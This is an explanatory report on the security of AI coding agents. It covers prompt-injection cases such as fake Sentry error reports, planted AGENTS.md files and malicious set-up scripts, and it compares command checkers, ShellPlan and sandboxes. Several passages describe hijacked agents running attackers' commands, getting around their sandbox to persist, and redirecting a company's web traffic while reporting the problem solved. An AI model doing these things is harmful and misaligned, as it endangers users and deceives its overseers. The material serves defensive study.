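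This was a demonstration, and the researchers don't report how many attempts it took. *AI coding agents can be tricked into installing malware* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) adds that almost every agent is open to the same attack. That is plausible, but 0DIN showed it only for Claude Code. Neither account includes a response from Anthropic.

Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show the user everything a set-up command will run, including the contents of scripts and anything the scripts download. Approval prompts would then be much more informative but longer to read, and a server could still send one file for inspection and a different one a minute later. Tom's Hardware suggests that strict control of network access could catch the attack, but notes that most programmers don't work under such control.

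### Agentjacking

An attacker can plant instructions without using a repository if the agent reads reports that anyone can submit. The service Sentry, for example, collects error reports from running programs so that programmers can fix faults. Many of the reports come from website visitors' browsers, so the key for sending them is public. The key can't be used to read anything, and Sentry considers it safe to publish.

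Before programmers connected agents to Sentry, a fake error report could waste someone's time but couldn't cause code to run. Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* argues more generally that text that is harmless in a database becomes "a candidate instruction" once an agent reads it.

In June 2026 the company Tenet Security demonstrated an attack it named agentjacking. Its researchers sent the error-tracking service Sentry fake error reports containing commands disguised as Sentry's own advice on fixing the fault. When a programmer asked an agent to deal with the outstanding errors, the agent read the fake report and ran the command.

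*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Tenet tried the technique on more than 100 real targets, with an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Agents ran the commands even when instructed to ignore untrusted data.

Hackread's *Agentjacking* also presents this as a demonstration. The demonstration went further than 0DIN's because agents at real companies ran Tenet's test code. CPO Magazine said it was unclear whether criminals had used the technique.

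Tenet also found 2,388 organisations whose public keys would let an attacker submit a fake report. Fewer are probably at risk, because the attack works only where somebody has connected a coding agent to Sentry and asks it to work through the errors.

SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says that Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June and that Sentry added a filter for malicious content. The filter may block known wording, but attackers can reword their fake error reports. CPO Magazine reports that Sentry considers the underlying problem "technically" impossible to fix and advises customers to put protective software between its service and their agents. Tenet, which sells security for agents, has released a free set of protective settings.

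Like Sentry, other services accept text from strangers. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* covers Tenet's follow-up in August, which used reports from Cloudflare and Datadog. Tenet found more than 2,700 public Datadog keys that an attacker could use to plant a fake alert. In the Cloudflare case, the security service blocked a malicious request, but the agent read the attacker's text in the record of the block. The agent could then redirect the company's web traffic to the attacker and report the problem as solved. This attack harms the company's online accounts, which an agent on a laptop can change if it has the user's credentials.

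### The instruction file in Downloads

The clearest sign that attackers are trying this on real users came in October 2026. Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, stopped an agent on a customer's computer from installing function-color, an npm package already known to be malicious, before any of the package's code ran. The company's *Markdown Is the New Executable* traced the instruction to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, with the install step near the end.

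Nobody knows how the file got there, but Forever points out that a web page can save a file to Downloads under a name the page's owner chooses, without the user clicking anything. David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the news site BleepingComputer tried this with Forever's test page. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file and showed a notification, while Brave prompted the user before saving it.

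The file has no effect until someone starts an agent where the agent will find it. People sometimes start agents in Downloads to tidy the folder or work on something they have just downloaded. Forever reports that about half its customers run an agent there, but its customers are companies, so the share of individual programmers who do this could be far lower. KIberblick reports that Claude Code also reads instruction files in the folders above the one where it starts. A file in Downloads could therefore affect even someone who unpacks a project there and starts the agent inside the project's own folder.

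Forever then tested the attack in a virtual machine. With the attacker's file, Codex ran the command in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened the calculator, and Forever ran the real package only once. The file led Codex to work around its own sandbox and change computer-wide settings, so the attacker's command would start again in later sessions on other projects.

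For Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own file instructing the agent to send its traffic to a server they controlled. If the agent complied, the server received the user's login token and could impersonate the model, sending back commands for the harness to run. This would move generation, the first of the six steps, from Anthropic's servers to the attacker's.

The accounts disagree about how often this worked. KIberblick and David report that about half the attempts changed the setting or obtained the token. VPNLab.io's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) instead reports that the researchers ran code in half of the attempts. KIberblick and VPNLab.io agree that code ran within the same session in about a fifth. Forever found Claude Code harder to fool than Codex, but the percentages don't measure the difference because the two agents read different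 files.

VPNLab.io reports that OpenAI and Anthropic didn't comment on the research, and that both advise users to start agents in a project's own folder. Forever thinks there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because the agents followed an instruction file, as they were designed to.

Providers should do more to protect users from planted instructions. macOS and Windows can mark files that come from the internet, and a harness could ask the user before following a marked instruction file. It could also require the user's approval for any change to its own settings. According to KIberblick, Claude normally needs approval for the change that Forever tested and often refuses to make it. These checks would miss some files, but they would make an instruction file that arrived by itself less dangerous than one the user wrote.

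Deleting a malicious file doesn't undo what an agent has already done by following it. Any settings the agent changed stay changed, and any stolen token still works. The user has to find and undo the changes and replace her credentials.

In May 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool for Java programs, added a crude instruction telling AI agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. *Friendly Fire* (2026), a brief from the AI Now Institute, reports that Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents didn't. The institute also showed that less obvious text in a code library could lead Claude Code and Codex to run an attacker's program during a security review, even with their automatic reviewers switched on.

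### Why models confuse data with instructions

An ordinary program can keep commands and data apart. For example, a shop's database can receive a command and a customer's name through separate channels, so it never runs what the customer types as a command.

A language model has no such second channel. It receives the provider's standing instructions, the user's request, the README and the last error message as one sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, and the model learns in training to give some parts more authority than others. But this is only a tendency, so persuasive text in a part with less authority can still change what the model does. A warning to ignore untrusted data is just more text in the same sequence, which may be why it didn't protect the agents in Tenet's tests.

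Training has made prompt injection less likely to succeed, but Anthropic doesn't expect any defence inside the model to work every time. The AI Now Institute calls confusing data with instructions an inherent limitation of these models.

Perfect labels wouldn't solve the problem either, because agents often have to act on what outsiders write. A user who asks for help setting up a project wants the agent to follow the README. Whether the agent should do so depends on who wrote the instructions and why, which it usually can't tell from the text. Likewise, an agent reading a Sentry report can't check whether a real crash produced it. Even an honest writer's instructions can be dangerous, as with the supplier documentation Schneier described, which named packages nobody had registered.

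People can also spread malicious instructions by discussing them. After the February exercise in which a colleague's prompt got Claude to send out cloud credentials, Anthropic's staff shared the prompt on the company's internal Slack. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff added distinctive text to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

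### Separating trusted from untrusted text

If the model can't reliably tell planted instructions from the user's, the harness can limit what reaches it. In Claude Code and Claude Cowork, a small, fast model can check the results of tool calls before the main model reads them. This adds a delay and misses some attacks, but Anthropic prefers it to looking for attacks afterwards, because the log of a successful attack shows only an authorised request.

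The check has to cover tools the user already trusts. A connector that fetches files from GitHub can pass every malware test and still deliver a README containing an attacker's instructions. Tools that run on somebody else's server can also change after the user approves them. Anthropic recommends trying unfamiliar tools on fake data first, in an environment where they can do little damage.

A stronger kind of separation uses two agents. One reads the untrusted text and returns only specific facts. The other can run commands but never sees that text. For a Sentry report, the first agent might return the error type, file name and line number. An instruction to install a package doesn't fit into any of those fields, so it doesn't reach the agent that could carry it out.

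This limits the attacker, but the reported facts can still be false. A fake report could name the wrong file and lead the second agent to change working code. If the first agent is also allowed to describe the problem in free text, an instruction can get through in that description. Anthropic warns that the arrangement can backfire, because the second agent may trust another agent's summary more than the raw report.

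Separation helps least when the user wants the agent to follow outside instructions. In 0DIN's demonstration, an agent that read the set-up notes and returned only the necessary commands would have returned the harmful one, because the project required it.

Untrusted text can also outlast the session in which it arrived. Agents increasingly keep files of notes and memories between sessions, and an agent will reread an instruction that gets into one of these files every time it starts. Anthropic expects harnesses will need to check such files at start-up more often, including those the agent wrote itself.

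## Judging a command by its text

A harness can't reliably determine where an instruction came from, but it always has the text of the command the model requests. Many harnesses therefore include a command checker, a program that examines each command before the shell runs it. A checker applies fixed rules, so fatigue and persuasive text in a README don't affect it as they can affect a human or model reviewer.

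### Allow, ask or deny

The checker first parses the command, splitting the text into the programs it would start and the arguments each would receive. It then compares these parts with its rules and returns one of three results. "Allow" sends the command to the shell, "deny" blocks it, and "ask" refers it to the user or a reviewing model.

*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which deny rules come first and override all others. Allow rules cover commands that someone considers harmless, such as reading a file that holds no secrets. If a command matches neither list, the user is asked to approve it. Since users approve nearly all of these requests, Chen and Lin argue that the deny list has to provide most of the protection.

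A deny rule matches the text of a command, but many different commands can often produce the same result. Chen and Lin tested 1,709 deny lists from GitHub and found that between 69% and 98.6% of them failed to fully block the operations they targeted. To complete a list, its author would have to add an average of 217 commands for the specific operations it targets. Some list authors had also left out versatile programs on purpose because their projects needed them.

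Allow lists fail more safely than deny lists, because a command that nobody anticipated needs the user's approval. But both lists have another weakness, because the same command text can do different things on different machines.

### One command on two machines

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) represents the effect of a command as a function, Eff(*s*, σ). The input *s* is the command's text, and σ is the state of the machine: the project's files, the other files on the disk, and the environment, a set of named values that programs inherit when they start. The function's value is the set of programs that start and the lasting changes to files. The checker's answer, δ(*s*), depends mainly on the text.

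Suppose an agent wants to empty a folder of old logs and has kept the folder's name in a variable called LOGS. It requests this command:

`rm -r "$LOGS/"*`

Before the shell runs the command, it replaces `$LOGS` with the variable's value and the star with the names of everything in that folder. Greenberg and Blatt (2019), in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, call this process word expansion and consider it a source of both the shell's power and its danger. The result depends on the machine:

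| | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Value of LOGS | `/home/ana/logs` | empty |
| What the command deletes | everything in `/home/ana/logs/` | everything in `/`, the top folder of the disk |
| Effect | the old logs disappear | every file the account may delete disappears |

With the two machines in states σ₁ and σ₂, Eff(*s*, σ₁) is what the user wanted and Eff(*s*, σ₂) is a disaster. A checker that receives only *s* must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong on the second machine if it allows the command and wrong on the first if it denies it. A better parser or more rules can't change this. The checker can ask the user to decide, but the prompt may show her only the same text.

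In 2015, an updater script for Steam, Valve's games platform, deleted users' files. *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, describes the bug. The script looked up its own folder, stored the name in a variable and, 342 lines later, deleted everything in that folder. If someone started the script from inside its own folder, the lookup failed and left the variable empty, and the script then deleted every file the user could delete.

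Coding agents make similar mistakes. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted files in Codex. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said this mostly happened when users had turned off both the sandbox and automatic review (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to set the HOME variable, which normally holds the location of the user's home directory, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

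Commands that look almost the same can also have opposite effects. *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compares two repairs to the Steam script that differ by one character. One version deletes the folder's contents only if the folder isn't the top of the disk, and the other only if it is. The most widely used tool for finding suspicious patterns in shell scripts couldn't distinguish the safe version from the unsafe one.

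A rule's meaning can also depend on the machine. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) reports that when a set of rules was moved from Windows to Linux, one rule kept its wording but protected something else. Windows ignores capitalization in variable names and Linux doesn't, so on Linux the name in the rule referred to a different variable or an empty one.

A checker on the user's machine can read some of σ itself. Jing's checker works out which files a command would touch, follows any links to their real locations, and judges those locations instead of the command's wording. Jing tried it on 65 test scripts, 25 of which made forbidden changes when run unchecked. With the checker on, none made forbidden changes, and all eight harmless scripts still ran.

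These were small tests, and Jing wrote both the rules and the test cases. The checker also has gaps that matter for the clean-up command. It analyzes each statement separately, so it doesn't carry over the value of LOGS if an agent sets it in one statement and deletes the folder in the next. It covers only files, so it can't assess what a network request would do.

### Rice's theorem

Even if a checker could read the whole of σ, it couldn't be right about every command, because a command can start a program of any complexity. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, states that if some programs do a certain thing and others don't, such as deleting the user's documents, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it does that thing.

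The proof works by showing that a perfect checker could solve a problem already known to be unsolvable. Imagine a checker that takes any program and always answers correctly whether it will delete the documents folder. Now take any program *P* that only does calculations, and write a new program *Q* with two steps:

1. Run *P* until it finishes.
2. Delete the documents folder.

*Q* deletes the documents if *P* finishes, and leaves them alone if *P* runs forever. The checker's answer about *Q* would therefore reveal whether *P* ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

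The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no laptop has. A checker could in principle work through every state a real machine can reach, but there are far too many states for this to be practical.

Some commands are easy to judge despite the theorem. A command to print the date, for example, clearly won't delete documents. Commands that start other programs, such as a build, a test run or a Python script, are harder to judge, and coding agents request them all the time. Sometimes the program isn't on the machine yet. In 0DIN's demonstration, the harmful command came from a server after the set-up script had started, so reading every file on the disk beforehand wouldn't have revealed it.

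### Refusing what the checker can't analyse

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is always right about all programs, but a checker can avoid approving unsafe commands if it also refuses some safe ones. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes an analysis that does this for scripts by calculating a set that contains every effect a script could have, and perhaps some that it couldn't. The script passes only if its author's declaration covers every effect in the set. When the analysis reaches code that it can't summarise, it records that the effect "could be anything", which no limited declaration covers.

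This approach would deny the clean-up command on both machines unless the checker knew the value of LOGS. It can also refuse a great many commands. Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues point out that almost any script is dangerous on some badly configured machine, so a tool that warned about every possibility would flag nearly every script.

Their own tool, SaSh, takes the opposite approach. It simulates a script with unknown values in place of the variables and looks for harm that would happen even when commands succeed. It generally explores failures only where the script itself provides for them, as with the Steam script's failed lookup. SaSh found 115 of 116 known bugs in 61 scripts, compared with 42 for the standard pattern-matching tool, and raised no false alarms on the corrected versions.

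SaSh would be useful for catching an agent's mistakes but would protect poorly against an attacker, because it treats any program that lacks a written description as having no effect.

A system can also limit what a command does while it runs, as a sandbox does, or hold its changes for review, as Zhong and colleagues do with YoloFS. Neither approach has to predict the command's effect from its text. A third approach is for a checker to accept only commands in a language simple enough to analyse, which is the basis of Li's proposed repair.

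### Checking and running the same plan

Most harnesses pass the original text of an approved command to the shell. The checker and the shell therefore each interpret that text, and they may interpret it differently. From July 2025 to October 2026, Li counted 171 public security advisories about ways to bypass approval of shell commands. Ten widely used agents accounted for 58 of them, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for the other 113. Li also tested the checkers in eight coding agents and found that every one allowed some commands whose effects broke the policy it was supposed to enforce.

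Li's repair, ShellPlan, interprets the text only once. It accepts a restricted version of the language of Bash, a common Linux shell, and handles a command in four steps:

1. It compiles the text into a plan, a structured list of the programs to start, their arguments and the files to open. If the text uses a feature outside the restricted language, ShellPlan stops and refers the command to the user.
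2. It checks the plan against the user's policy. For 20 common tools, it also has a description of the options and arguments that are safe, and it refers anything else to the user.
3. It fills in the variables and file names itself, then checks the resulting arguments again. At this point it is using the real σ.
4. It starts each program in the plan directly, without giving any text to a shell.

Li proves that if ShellPlan rejects a command at the first two steps, no part of that command runs. If it accepts the command, every program ShellPlan starts is either a checked step of the plan or one of its own fixed tests. Li also proves a limit on which files an accepted plan can change, but this proof assumes that the 20 tools behave as described and that the software outside the project folder is trustworthy.

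With the read-only policy that Li used for many of the tests, ShellPlan would refer the clean-up command to the user on both machines, because deletion isn't on the list of permitted actions. This would prevent the disaster on the second machine but would also stop a useful command on the first.

The theorems don't cover programs such as test runners, which execute whatever code the project contains. When Li added a popular Python test runner to the permitted programs, 44 of the 398 commands that ShellPlan accepted had effects outside the policy, and all 44 were test runs. A checker can confirm that a command starts the right test program, but by Rice's theorem it can't determine in general what the tests will do.

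### What ShellPlan blocks and what it costs

ShellPlan let through none of 4,174 harmful commands in Li's test collections. Li also had ten models carry out 90 attack tasks and 100 legitimate ones in total under each of four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded, out of 90 | Legitimate tasks completed, out of 100 | Typical checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 62 | 93 | none |
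| The checker from Roo Code, a coding agent | 56 | 84 | 2 milliseconds |
| A model on a remote server | 6 | 87 | 6 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1 millisecond |

ShellPlan was the safest arrangement, but the models completed the fewest legitimate tasks with it. The loss of 19 tasks is partly due to the choice of tasks, because 40 of the 100 were designed to use shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support. On the 60 ordinary programming tasks, the models completed 49 with ShellPlan and 53 without a checker.

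ShellPlan mostly hindered weaker models. The six most capable models completed all 36 of their legitimate tasks with it, often by rewriting a command after a refusal. The four smaller models completed 18 of their 40 legitimate tasks, compared with 33 when nothing checked their commands. ShellPlan would therefore hinder someone running a small open-weight model on a laptop more than someone using a provider's best model.

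No user was available to answer questions in these tests, so every "ask" became a refusal. With a user present, more tasks would probably succeed. But people approve most prompts, so some attacks on ShellPlan might also succeed, whereas none did in these tests.

Li also replayed recorded sessions from real programming projects. In one group, ShellPlan accepted 343 of 456 steps that only read files. In another it accepted none of 108, because the agent began every command by changing to the project's folder, and ShellPlan doesn't support that. This looks fixable, and Li thinks a later version could keep track of the current folder, but until then ShellPlan would be almost unusable with that agent.

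The proofs cover only the design, so programmers can still make mistakes when implementing it. Li's reviews of two earlier versions found 14 security faults, and the tested version has one known weakness in how it protects a project's version-control files.

Other kinds of strict rules also have drawbacks. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under restrictions common in companies, such as read-only files and limited network access. Under the strictest policy, success rates fell by up to 18.3 percentage points and costs rose by up to 167.3%. Agents tended to keep trying until they ran out of time or produced a wrong answer, instead of stopping early and reporting the problem.

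### Screening on the provider's servers

A provider that screens generated code before sending it sees the same text as a checker on the laptop, but knows much less about the machine's state, σ. It can't look up the value of LOGS or list the files in a folder. When an agent is working, the provider knows what earlier commands have printed, which may be out of date. When a user will copy the command from a chat, the provider knows only what she has mentioned.

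The provider also can't follow ShellPlan's third step, because the shell fills in the variables after the text has left the provider's servers. The provider therefore has to choose the same answer for every machine that might run the text.

That choice depends on how often the command would do harm. Let *p* be the share of machines where it is harmful, *L* the loss on such a machine, and *c* the cost of a refusal to a user for whom the command would have been fine. Refusing does less damage on average when

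*pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*

Suppose the clean-up command would destroy a week's work (2,400 minutes) on a machine where LOGS is empty, and a refusal would waste two minutes for each other user. Refusing then saves time on average if LOGS is empty on more than about one machine in 1,200. These figures are assumptions, and the provider would have trouble replacing them with real ones because it rarely finds out what a command did.

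The provider can do more by changing the text than by judging it. Shell languages have a way of writing a variable so that the command stops with an error if the variable is empty:

`rm -r "${LOGS:?}/"*`

On the first machine this deletes the old logs, as before. On the second it prints an error and deletes nothing. A provider could train its models to write commands in this form, which would protect users whose machines it knows nothing about. This form wouldn't help if LOGS held the name of the wrong folder. The disk-cleaning script started one folder too high, in a folder that existed. Neither reading the script nor checking for an empty variable could have revealed that the user kept her documents there.

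## Sandboxes and virtual machines on the user's computer

A sandbox can limit the damage even from a command that nobody could judge by its text, because the operating system blocks the command from accessing anything outside the boundary. If the disk-cleaning script had run in a sandbox that allowed changes only in the folder of old logs, it would still have started one folder too high, but it couldn't have deleted the user's documents. But if she had given the agent access to her whole home directory, the documents would have been inside the boundary and the sandbox wouldn't have protected them.

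### How a sandbox limits a command

The harness asks the operating system to start each command with fewer permissions than the user has. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that every process the command starts has the same limits. The sandbox therefore restricts programs that a command checker can't detect, such as the dozens that a test run may start but that don't appear in the command's text.

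Each operating system sandboxes processes differently. On macOS, the harness writes a profile listing what a process may and may not do, and a built-in feature called Seatbelt enforces it.

On Linux, many harnesses use bubblewrap, a small open-source program that gives a command a restricted view of the machine. In Codex, according to Barbaste and colleagues, the whole disk is read-only to the command except for certain folders. The user's other processes are hidden from it, and it has no outside network connection.

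Linux also has Landlock, a kernel feature that lets a program restrict its own access to files and network ports without an administrator's help. Codex relied on Landlock in November 2025, as *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes. By July 2026, Codex had moved to bubblewrap and kept Landlock only as a fallback.

When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows had no suitable sandbox, so users had to either approve nearly every command or let Codex run without restrictions. One of Microsoft's own sandboxes works only when an app's needs are known in advance, which isn't the case for a coding agent. Another, which the Home edition of Windows doesn't include, opens a separate, disposable desktop without the user's tools or files.

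OpenAI's first Windows sandbox controlled file changes well but couldn't reliably block network access. It set environment variables that sent network traffic to a dead address, but programs that ignored those variables could still connect. The current version runs commands under separate Windows accounts, whose network access the Windows firewall can block. The user needs administrator rights to set it up.

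### Files and the network

In Claude Code's sandbox, a command can change files only in the folder where the user started the agent and its subfolders, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*. The command's network traffic has to pass through a proxy outside the sandbox, which allows connections only to approved domains. When a command tries to reach a new domain, the user decides whether to allow it. Codex has similar limits on files but gives commands no internet access unless the user allows it.

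A sandbox needs both kinds of limit. The table shows what malicious or mistaken code could do if the sandbox had one, both or neither.

| | Network limited to approved sites | Network open |
|---|---|---|
| Files limited to the project folder | It can damage the project, and can send out the project's files only through an approved site. | It can damage the project, and can send the project's files and any keys in them to anyone. |
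| Whole disk open | It can damage every file the user can change. It can send out any file through an approved site, or alter another program that will later run without limits. | It can do anything the user can do. |

By default, Claude Code and Codex fall between the two rows. They limit where a command can write but let it read almost the whole disk, including the places where programmers keep passwords and keys, so only the network limit protects those secrets from theft. In Anthropic's February exercise, in which Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address, these defaults would have let a command read the credentials. The proxy would then have displayed a request for approval of the unfamiliar domain, and a user who trusted the colleague's prompt might well have approved it.

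Users can close this hole by blocking commands from reading anything in the home directory except the project. This doesn't protect keys stored in environment variables, so Google's Gemini CLI removes variables that appear to contain keys before it runs each command.

A sandbox's write limit stops the clean-up command with the empty LOGS variable from deleting files outside the project folder. The command still deletes everything in the project folder, because the agent has to be able to write there. Codex, however, makes the project's version-control folder read-only, so the user could restore any work she had saved to version control.

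### The 84% fall in approval prompts

Anthropic introduced this sandbox in October 2025 to reduce approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that the sandbox cut approval prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. One of its two modes reduces prompts by letting commands run without approval inside the sandbox's boundary. A command that needs something outside the boundary goes through the usual approval process. The other mode has the same limits but still prompts the user about every command.

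The 84% figure measures interruptions, not harm. Users approved nearly all of Claude Code's prompts, so most of the missing prompts would have changed nothing. The figure also comes from Anthropic's own staff, who may give their agents different work than other people do. And it doesn't show that users read the remaining prompts more carefully, which users in Yan's experiment didn't seem to do.

The stronger argument for the sandbox is that the operating system still limits commands that nobody reviews. Within the project folder, though, a sandboxed command can change files without a prompt, even if the user has told Claude Code to ask before each edit.

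### Which harnesses have a sandbox

Barbaste and colleagues examined eleven harnesses in July 2026 and found that three used the operating system's own sandboxing features as a main defence, three let the user choose where commands run, and five had no sandbox.

| Harness | Sandbox on the user's machine | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Seatbelt, bubblewrap, or OpenAI's own design on Windows | Yes |
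| Claude Code | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | No |
| Gemini CLI | Seatbelt, bubblewrap, containers, or restricted processes on Windows | Not reported |
| OpenHands | Containers, with remote machines as an alternative | Depends on the set-up |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Containers or bubblewrap | Depends on the set-up |
| Hermes | None for local commands; the user can send them to a container or another machine | No |
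| Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider, OpenClaw | None built in | No |

OpenAI says that Codex applies the sandbox automatically in its default permissions mode. According to OpenAI, the ChatGPT desktop app now takes the same approach, with a standard mode that lets the agent work in the current folder but requires the user's approval before it uses the internet. The full-access option appears in the app's menu only after the user enables it in the settings.

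In Claude Code, the user has to turn the sandbox on. On a Mac it then works straight away, but Linux users may first have to install bubblewrap and, on recent versions of Ubuntu, change a security setting. According to Anthropic's guide, native Windows support is planned. Without the sandbox, users rely on auto mode's classifier or their own answers to permission prompts.

The sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it and follow the permission settings instead. If Claude controls the screen, it does so on the user's real desktop.

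If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code displays a warning and runs commands without it. If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude can ask to run it again outside. That request goes through the usual approval process, so a user who approves it carelessly can lose the sandbox's protection for that command. Users can switch off both behaviours, so that Claude Code stops if the sandbox can't start and Claude can't ask for exceptions. Anthropic recommends that companies that require a sandbox make Claude Code stop when it can't start one, and this would also suit an individual who wants to leave an agent unattended.

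Pi has no sandbox, and its programmers argue in the documentation that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". This worry is reasonable for products that warn users when a sandbox is missing and then run anyway. But a partial sandbox would probably have prevented some of the recorded accidents, such as GPT-5.6's deletions of home directories. Pi's users can add a sandbox as an extension, but this helps only those who know they need one.

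Hermes and OpenCode have no operating-system sandbox, though each has more than half a million lines of code. Hermes instead scans files for planted instructions and blocks a short list of disastrous commands, even when the user has switched off approval prompts. These defences check the text of files and commands, so they can miss a harmful command that a sandbox would contain.

### Speed and convenience

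Sandboxes take time to start, and an agent may run dozens of commands a minute. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a sandbox for Linux that adds about five milliseconds to each command. The paper also gives approximate start-up times for several alternatives. The last column of the table assumes a long session of 500 commands, with a new sandbox for each.

| Method | Start-up time | Total for 500 commands (assumption) |
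|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 milliseconds | 3 seconds |
| bubblewrap and similar tools | 30 milliseconds | 15 seconds |
| Firecracker, a small virtual machine | 100 milliseconds | 50 seconds |
| gVisor | 200 milliseconds | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| Docker containers, without administrator rights | 300 milliseconds | 2 minutes 30 seconds |

Even the slowest method adds a few minutes to a session that may last hours, and a harness can avoid most of that delay by keeping one container open. Once a program is running, a sandbox can have almost no effect on its speed. In Wang and Zheng's tests, the database program Redis handled about 75,000 requests a second with or without Sandlock, and roughly a quarter fewer in a Docker container.

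Sandlock is fast because the kernel enforces most of its rules directly. A separate program, the supervisor, makes decisions that depend on what the command is doing, such as whether it may contact a particular address. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so the command can't change the address after the check. Similarly, Li's ShellPlan runs only the plan it has checked.

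Sandlock can also hold back a command's file changes until the user accepts or discards them, much as YoloFS does, but Sandlock can't take back anything the command has sent over the network.

Slowness doesn't seem to be the main reason people work without a sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports an informal survey of 68 users of coding agents. Of the 33 who had used a separate sandbox, eight complained about having to set up their tools and logins again, eight about network problems, seven about sharing files with the sandbox, and four about slowness.

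Only 26 of the 68 (38.2%) were using a sandbox at the time. A third of those surveyed worked in security, so Prasakis expects the true share to be lower. But the question may have missed people who had a sandbox without thinking of it as one. Codex, which 26 of the 68 used, turns its sandbox on automatically. Seven of the 35 people who said they had never used a sandbox also said the one built into their agent was enough.

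Twenty-one of those 35 had never considered using a sandbox. A sandbox that is on by default would protect them without their having to think about it, but a faster one wouldn't help them.

A default sandbox still has to let people work. Some common programming tools, including Docker, fail inside Claude Code's sandbox, so the user has to list them as exceptions. In its account of auto mode, Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. Each exception weakens the sandbox's protection, and a user who adds one after a failed build is likely to be thinking about fixing the build rather than about security.

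### A virtual machine for Claude Cowork

Like ordinary containers, the sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex share the host's kernel and are exposed to its bugs. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel bugs from the threats Sandlock is meant to stop. A virtual machine gives stronger isolation. It is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the host. An attacker who took over the virtual machine would still have to break through the hypervisor to reach the host.

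Anthropic chose this design for Claude Cowork, which uses the hypervisor built into macOS or Windows to run a Linux virtual machine. The machine can access only two folders on the user's disk: the one she selects and one containing Claude's settings. Her passwords stay in the host's password store, and the virtual machine gets only a temporary token with limited permissions, which Anthropic can cancel separately.

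The user or her employer can share a folder as read-only, read and write, or read and write without deletion. If the disk-cleaning script had run with the last setting, it couldn't have deleted her documents or the old logs, so she would have had to delete the logs herself.

At first the whole agent, including its loop, ran inside the virtual machine. Anthropic valued this because nothing outside the virtual machine could exempt the agent from its restrictions. In Claude Code, by contrast, a program outside the sandbox decides which commands run inside it, and a planted instruction or a tired user can lead that program to run a command outside the sandbox.

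But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork couldn't respond at all. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine. Now, when the virtual machine breaks, Claude can still respond and help the user find the fault.

Anthropic says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits what the agent's code can do with files and the network. That is plausible for the code, but the loop is now ordinary software on the host, and it handles text that outsiders may have written. A bug in the loop would be more serious than before, because it no longer runs inside the virtual machine.

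Anthropic also moved some add-on tools, local programs that connect Claude to other software such as a database, out of the virtual machine. Inside it, they were hard to inspect, and updates to the machine sometimes broke them. Some had to run on the host because they worked with other programs there. Anthropic now treats them like any other software the user installs, so the virtual machine doesn't limit what they can do.

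Isolation has another cost for companies, whose security software can't see what happens inside the virtual machine.

### SideKernel and other research designs

Prasakis built SideKernel to give programmers on Macs the same kind of isolation with less work. When the user types its name in a terminal, SideKernel starts a small virtual machine that shares the current folder. To get a file from anywhere else, Claude needs the user to approve the request on the host. A proxy on the host adds the user's login details to Claude's outgoing requests, so they don't have to stay in the virtual machine.

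Prasakis tested convenience, not speed. One test was whether installed packages remained after a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes, a commercial product, each passed 19 of 23 tests, and three other products passed 12 each. SideKernel had an advantage because Prasakis wrote both it and the tests, which were based on complaints from the survey.

SideKernel trades some security for convenience. It automatically shares the current folder, so the agent can damage anything in it, and internet access stays on until somebody switches it off. Nobody has formally reviewed its security. It also runs Linux, so a programmer can't use it to test a Mac app.

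Other researchers have measured how much time isolation adds. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveys several designs, including IsolateGPT and DeltaBox. IsolateGPT keeps an agent's add-on apps separate from one another and adds less than 30% to the running time of most requests. DeltaBox saves and restores the state of a sandbox within a few milliseconds by storing only what has changed. At that speed, a harness could save a copy before every command and undo any command that went wrong. As with Sandlock, this can undo changes to files but can't retrieve data that has already left the machine.

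### Files that left through an approved domain

Cowork's virtual machine had a list of approved domains, which included api.anthropic.com, the address of Anthropic's API, because the product can't work without it. An outsider showed Anthropic how an attacker could use this address to steal a user's files.

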